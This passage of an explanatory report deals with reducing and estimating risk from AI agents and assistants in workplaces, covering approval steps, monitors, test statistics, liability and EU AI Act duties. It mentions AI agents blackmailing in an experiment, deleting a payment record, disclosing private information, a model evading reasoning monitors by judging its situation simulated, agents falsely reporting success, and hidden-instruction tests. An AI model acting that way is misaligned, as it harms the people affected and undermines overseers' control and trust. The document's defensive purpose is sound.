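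Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers behind the blackmail experiment, told VentureBeat in 2025 that permission barriers already kept most AI systems from taking the harmful actions in the study. The team recommended giving agents only the information they need and requiring human oversight of irreversible actions. An agent that schedules meetings, for example, doesn't need to read an executive's private messages. But narrow permissions make an agent less useful, and they don't prevent mistakes in permitted actions, such as submitting a leave request with the wrong dates.

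An approval step can catch some of those mistakes. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 200 of them are irreversible, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each irreversible action needs ten hours a month. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 500 hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving them without reading.

The reviewer also needs the right information. Zhou and colleagues found that people shown single pages from the harmful tasks flagged only 2 of 144, but the same people never chose to carry out the harmful action when they judged complete tasks. An approval screen for the spa booking should therefore show Mei's record next to the hot tub's temperature.

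Asking the agent to approve its own action is a weak substitute. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asked it whether to continue, harmful bookings fell by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. The question helped more when the fact about the person was in the site's own record than when the agent had read it earlier in an email.

The person who gave the instruction may also be the wrong person to approve the action. The founder would have approved the deletion of his own $35,000 payment, so the approval should come from the lawyer, who had already asked to see the figure before anyone sent it.

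Automatic monitors can check more actions than people can. Anthropic tested the monitor in its coding tool, which blocks dangerous actions before they run, on three incidents and found that it would have stopped two. Anthropic's new live monitors, which also block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Other new monitors, which check a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the model's surroundings as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

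Making actions reversible limits the damage from those that get through. If the start-up's file system had kept earlier versions, someone could have restored the deleted line about the payment. A bookings system can hold a reservation for an hour before confirming it, and an email system can also delay messages before sending them. But the disclosure of a colleague's pregnancy can't be undone once people in the department have read the email, so disclosures need approval even when the agent could easily delete the message afterwards.

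## Estimating the risk that remains and who answers for it

Some failures get past even limited permissions and approval steps. A deployer can estimate how many from its own tests, but the estimate depends on the number of tests, how closely they resemble real use, and whether the protections tend to fail on the same requests.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a company puts 1,000 questions to its leave assistant and finds no wrong answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

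(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to 300 wrong answers in 100,000 requests. To lower that limit to 0.01%, it would need 30,000 clean tests. A single failure in 1,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.47%.

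### Matching the tests to real use

The limit applies only to requests like the ones tested. Suppose all 1,000 test questions concern a single rule, but 5% of employees' real questions need several documents and the assistant gets 20% of those wrong. Then at least 1% of all its answers are wrong, which is more than three times the limit estimated from the test.

The company can get a better estimate by sorting past questions into types, testing each type, and weighting the results by how often employees ask each type of question. The figures in this table are invented.

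| Kind of question | Share of real requests | Failures in tests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 85% | 2 of 400 | 425 |
| Several documents | 12% | 20 of 400 | 600 |
| No answer in the documents | 3% | 24 of 200 | 360 |
| Total | 100% | 46 of 1,000 | 1,385 |

The assistant failed 4.6% of the tests, but the weighted estimate is 1.4% because difficult questions made up a much larger share of the tests than of the questions employees ask. This estimate is still uncertain. The assistant failed two of the 400 tests on simple questions, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6% on those questions. That rate would add about 900 failures to the total, so the company should probably run more tests on simple questions.

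It also has to consider how much harm each failure does. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One disclosure of a colleague's illness may matter more than 100 wrong answers about the canteen.

Results from one set of documents may not apply to another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 45 citation errors in machine-learning papers and 45 in astrophysics papers. Three AI reviewers, working without tools, caught 47.4% of the errors in machine learning and only 16.7% in astrophysics. A reader who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, compared with four in astrophysics. But if the machine-learning papers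 had contained the same mix of easy and hard errors as the astrophysics papers, the reviewers would still have caught 39.6% of them, so the mix explains only about 8 of the 31 percentage points between the two rates. A company that tests a checker on HR policies can't assume it will work as well on engineering manuals.

### Right once and right every time

An assistant can answer a question correctly for one employee and incorrectly for the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this inconsistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or reordering letters. They wrote 136 questions, each in four similar versions, and had 18 models answer every version six times without tools.

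The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The average for the same five models was 86%. For one version, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c is the number of correct tries and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets five of the six right scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, on four. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the chance of 16 correct answers.

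| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart in accuracy on a single try but 29 points apart over 16 tries. A buyer who looked only at single-try accuracy could miss most of the difference.

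These figures don't estimate error rates in office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The nine best models answered 83–97% of the text-only questions correctly on all 16 tries. Refusals also counted as failures, and without them Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

If each try independently had a 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so asking again would not have helped. The rest came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and a company that tests each question only once can easily miss these errors.

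Rewording test questions is a cheap way to get more information. For the 12 best models, the correlation ρ between failures on different versions of a question was only 0.09 to 0.20. If a company writes m versions of each question, n tests are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At those correlations, 1,000 tests made from 250 questions in four versions are worth 625 to 790. With no failures, the rule of three then gives a limit of 0.4–0.5% instead of 0.3%. This assumes that questions about company policy behave like the ones in the benchmark. Rewording also doesn't add new subjects, so the company still needs enough different questions.

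### Why layers do not simply multiply

A company might protect against bad answers with three layers: a safety-tuned model, an automatic filter and a second model that checks the result. Suppose each layer misses 10% of bad answers. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of bad answers get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of the bad answers are of a kind that each layer misses 80% of the time, perhaps because they are in an unusual language. Each layer can still miss 10% overall if it misses about 6.3% of the rest. The share that gets past all three is then

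0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 2.6%

This is about 26 times as many as the independent calculation predicts, and nearly all are of the difficult kind. The next table shows the effect of adding more layers with the same weakness.

| Number of layers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

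If 5,000 of 100,000 answers would be bad without protection, three layers let through about 5 of them if the layers fail independently and about 130 if they share the weakness. An attacker who discovers the weakness can send only the difficult kind of request, and 0.8³, or 51%, of the resulting bad answers would then get past all three layers.

Models from different companies share weaknesses, so a checking model from another provider may be less independent than it seems. Kelly and colleagues looked at questions that at least three models failed, each of which had four versions. The hardest version accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures fell on a random version. In one case, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a question about the positions of objects, though they rarely failed the other three.

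A layer that works differently from the others can help more than another similar one. If the third layer missed 10% of every kind of bad answer, including the difficult kind, only 0.36% would get through. A permission filter in the search is one such layer, because it keeps out a confidential file no matter how a request is worded.

### Testing the whole system

Each layer would show the same 10% miss rate in separate tests whether or not the layers share a weakness, so the company has to test the layers together to find out how many bad answers get through. For the leave assistant, this means using the real corpus, search, permissions, instructions, model and filters, and checking the answers that appear on the employee's screen.

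The test questions should include ordinary questions from the logs, questions that no document answers, questions whose answer changed recently and requests that break company rules. Testers should sign in as employees with different permissions and ask for files they may not open. They should also place a document with a hidden instruction in a copy of the corpus and see whether the assistant follows the instruction. If the assistant can take actions, testers should check the records it changed, since it may report success when it has done something else.

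When a test fails, saved copies of the search results, the draft answer and the checker's result help the company find the cause. If the search missed the leave policy, for example, testers can supply the policy by hand and ask the question again. A correct answer then suggests that the search caused the failure, while a wrong one suggests that the model has a problem too.

This becomes harder when several agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an automatic method that traces unsupported statements and bad citations to the agent responsible. The method's results agreed substantially with the judgments of human annotators, who needed about ten minutes per task. But according to the paper, tracing errors can make a system look more or less reliable than it is.

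When the company repeats the tests after changing the model, the instructions or the documents, small differences in the results can be due to chance. This could be so even if one version fails 10 of 1,000 questions and the next fails 20 of 1,000 different ones. Using the same questions for both versions makes a real difference easier to detect, because the company can look at the questions that only one version failed.

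### How well people catch errors

Many companies treat a human reviewer as the last layer of protection. Some evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, where clinicians check notes drafted by software. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

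Reviewers may catch fewer errors in a language model's answers than in speech recognition transcripts. Speech recognition often produces an odd word that stands out, but an invented policy can read as smoothly as a real one. A clinician checking a transcript may also remember the consultation, while an employee asks about parental leave because she doesn't know the rule. Even a professional can miss invented quotations, as the lawyer in the *Farris* case did.

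Good writing is a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a small experiment in which 49 healthcare professionals evaluated replies to patients, ten from GPT-3.5 and ten from doctors. GPT-3.5's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but the two sets of replies did not differ significantly in accuracy. The experiment did not measure how many errors a reviewer would catch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots almost always had to edit AI drafts before sending them, but the number of edits does not measure errors caught either, because clinicians may have changed the tone and missed a wrong dose.

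People also make mistakes on easy tasks. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, individual people without tools answered 90.8% of the final benchmark's original questions correctly. When asked about a treaty that never existed, three of four people named a real one. But people and models tended to have difficulty with different subjects. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was hard for models. A person may therefore catch errors that a second model would miss, although checking an answer is a different task from solving the problem.

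A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding answers with known errors to their normal work. If they catch 40 of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors should include omissions and real citations that don't support the answer. Someone must remove the planted answers before anyone relies on them.

### What incident records can show

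A record of past incidents can show that a failure is possible, how it happened and what damage it did. It usually can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many similar requests went well or how many failures went unnoticed. If three employees complain about wrong answers in a year, there were about 150 wrong answers if one in 50 people who receive one complains, but about six if half do.

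Publicity and disclosure policies also affect the totals, as they do in METR's list of agent incidents. Official records will leave out many everyday errors. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A wrong answer that makes an employee lose two days of leave would probably not count.

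Research on invented citations offers a better way to estimate frequency. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures the share of references in scientific papers that match no known work, and compares that share before and after language models came into use. Some references failed to match even before then, because of typing errors or gaps in databases, so the paper uses the increase over that earlier rate to estimate how many references language models invented.

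A company could do the same with corrections to leave records. If HR corrected 40 of every 10,000 records before it introduced the assistant and 55 afterwards, the assistant may have caused about 15 of the 55. A new leave policy in the same year could also explain the increase, so the company should compare departments that use the assistant with departments that don't.

Incident counts can understate the risk, and tests can overstate it. *GhostCite* (2026) calls its count of invalid citations in papers a conservative lower bound, because its method could miss invented references that closely resemble real ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* treats rates from tests of models alone as a likely upper bound, because people catch some errors before publication. But a test gives an upper bound only if its questions are at least as difficult as those in real use. *GhostCite* also tested models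 by asking them for a fixed number of citations in each field, and cautions that the resulting rates may not reflect everyday use.

### Who answers to the customer

A company may have to pay when its chatbot gives a customer wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada did not allow applications after travel and refused him the refund.

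In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

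The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which gave the correct rule, but this did not protect the airline. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. A company that relies on citations to shift responsibility to the reader could face the same objection.

Air Canada also relied on its contract with passengers but did not submit the relevant terms, so the tribunal did not accept that defence. A company with a clear, well-documented disclaimer might do better. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which required the tribunal to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Good test records could help a company argue that it took such care, but the decision doesn't establish how much testing would be enough.

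The case has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a legal discussion list, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The case also provides no evidence about language models in particular, because Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used.

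### Voluntary guidance and EU duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide, in July 2024. It lists 12 risks, including false statements, data privacy and overreliance on AI, and suggests actions for managing them. It advises organisations not to draw broad conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, and to check the sources and citations in the system's output before and during use. The guide doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so each organisation has to choose its own.

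The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties, and the main ones for deployers apply to high-risk systems. An assistant that only answers questions about the handbook would probably not be high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would be. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties for such systems. The deployer must

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
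- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk of the kind the Act defines
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

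*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that providers need. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

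Some duties already apply. The bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and most of the Act's other rules followed in August 2026. Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the 2026 regulation relaxed this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Data protection and employment law also apply, so an assistant that reveals a colleague's illness can cause legal trouble even if it is not high-risk.

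### What contracts leave with the deployer

Providers' standard terms for business customers commonly protect them against copyright claims over a model's output, but exclude any promise that the output is accurate. The terms also tend to cap the provider's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a company that paid $50,000 in fees and lost $400,000 because of wrong answers could recover at most $50,000, and only if it could show the provider was liable. Terms differ between providers, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

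These terms apply only between the company and the provider. They would not normally stop a customer like Moffatt from claiming against the company, which would then have to try to recover the money from the provider.

Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, the provider of such a system and the company that supplies its model will need a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system, for example by turning a general assistant into a tool that ranks applicants. The original provider must then share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that plans such a change therefore needs to look for that exclusion before signing the contract.

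The contract also affects how well the company can estimate its risk. It may let the provider replace the model without notice. The company can ask for enough notice to repeat its tests before employees start using a new model, and for permission to include harmful questions in those tests.
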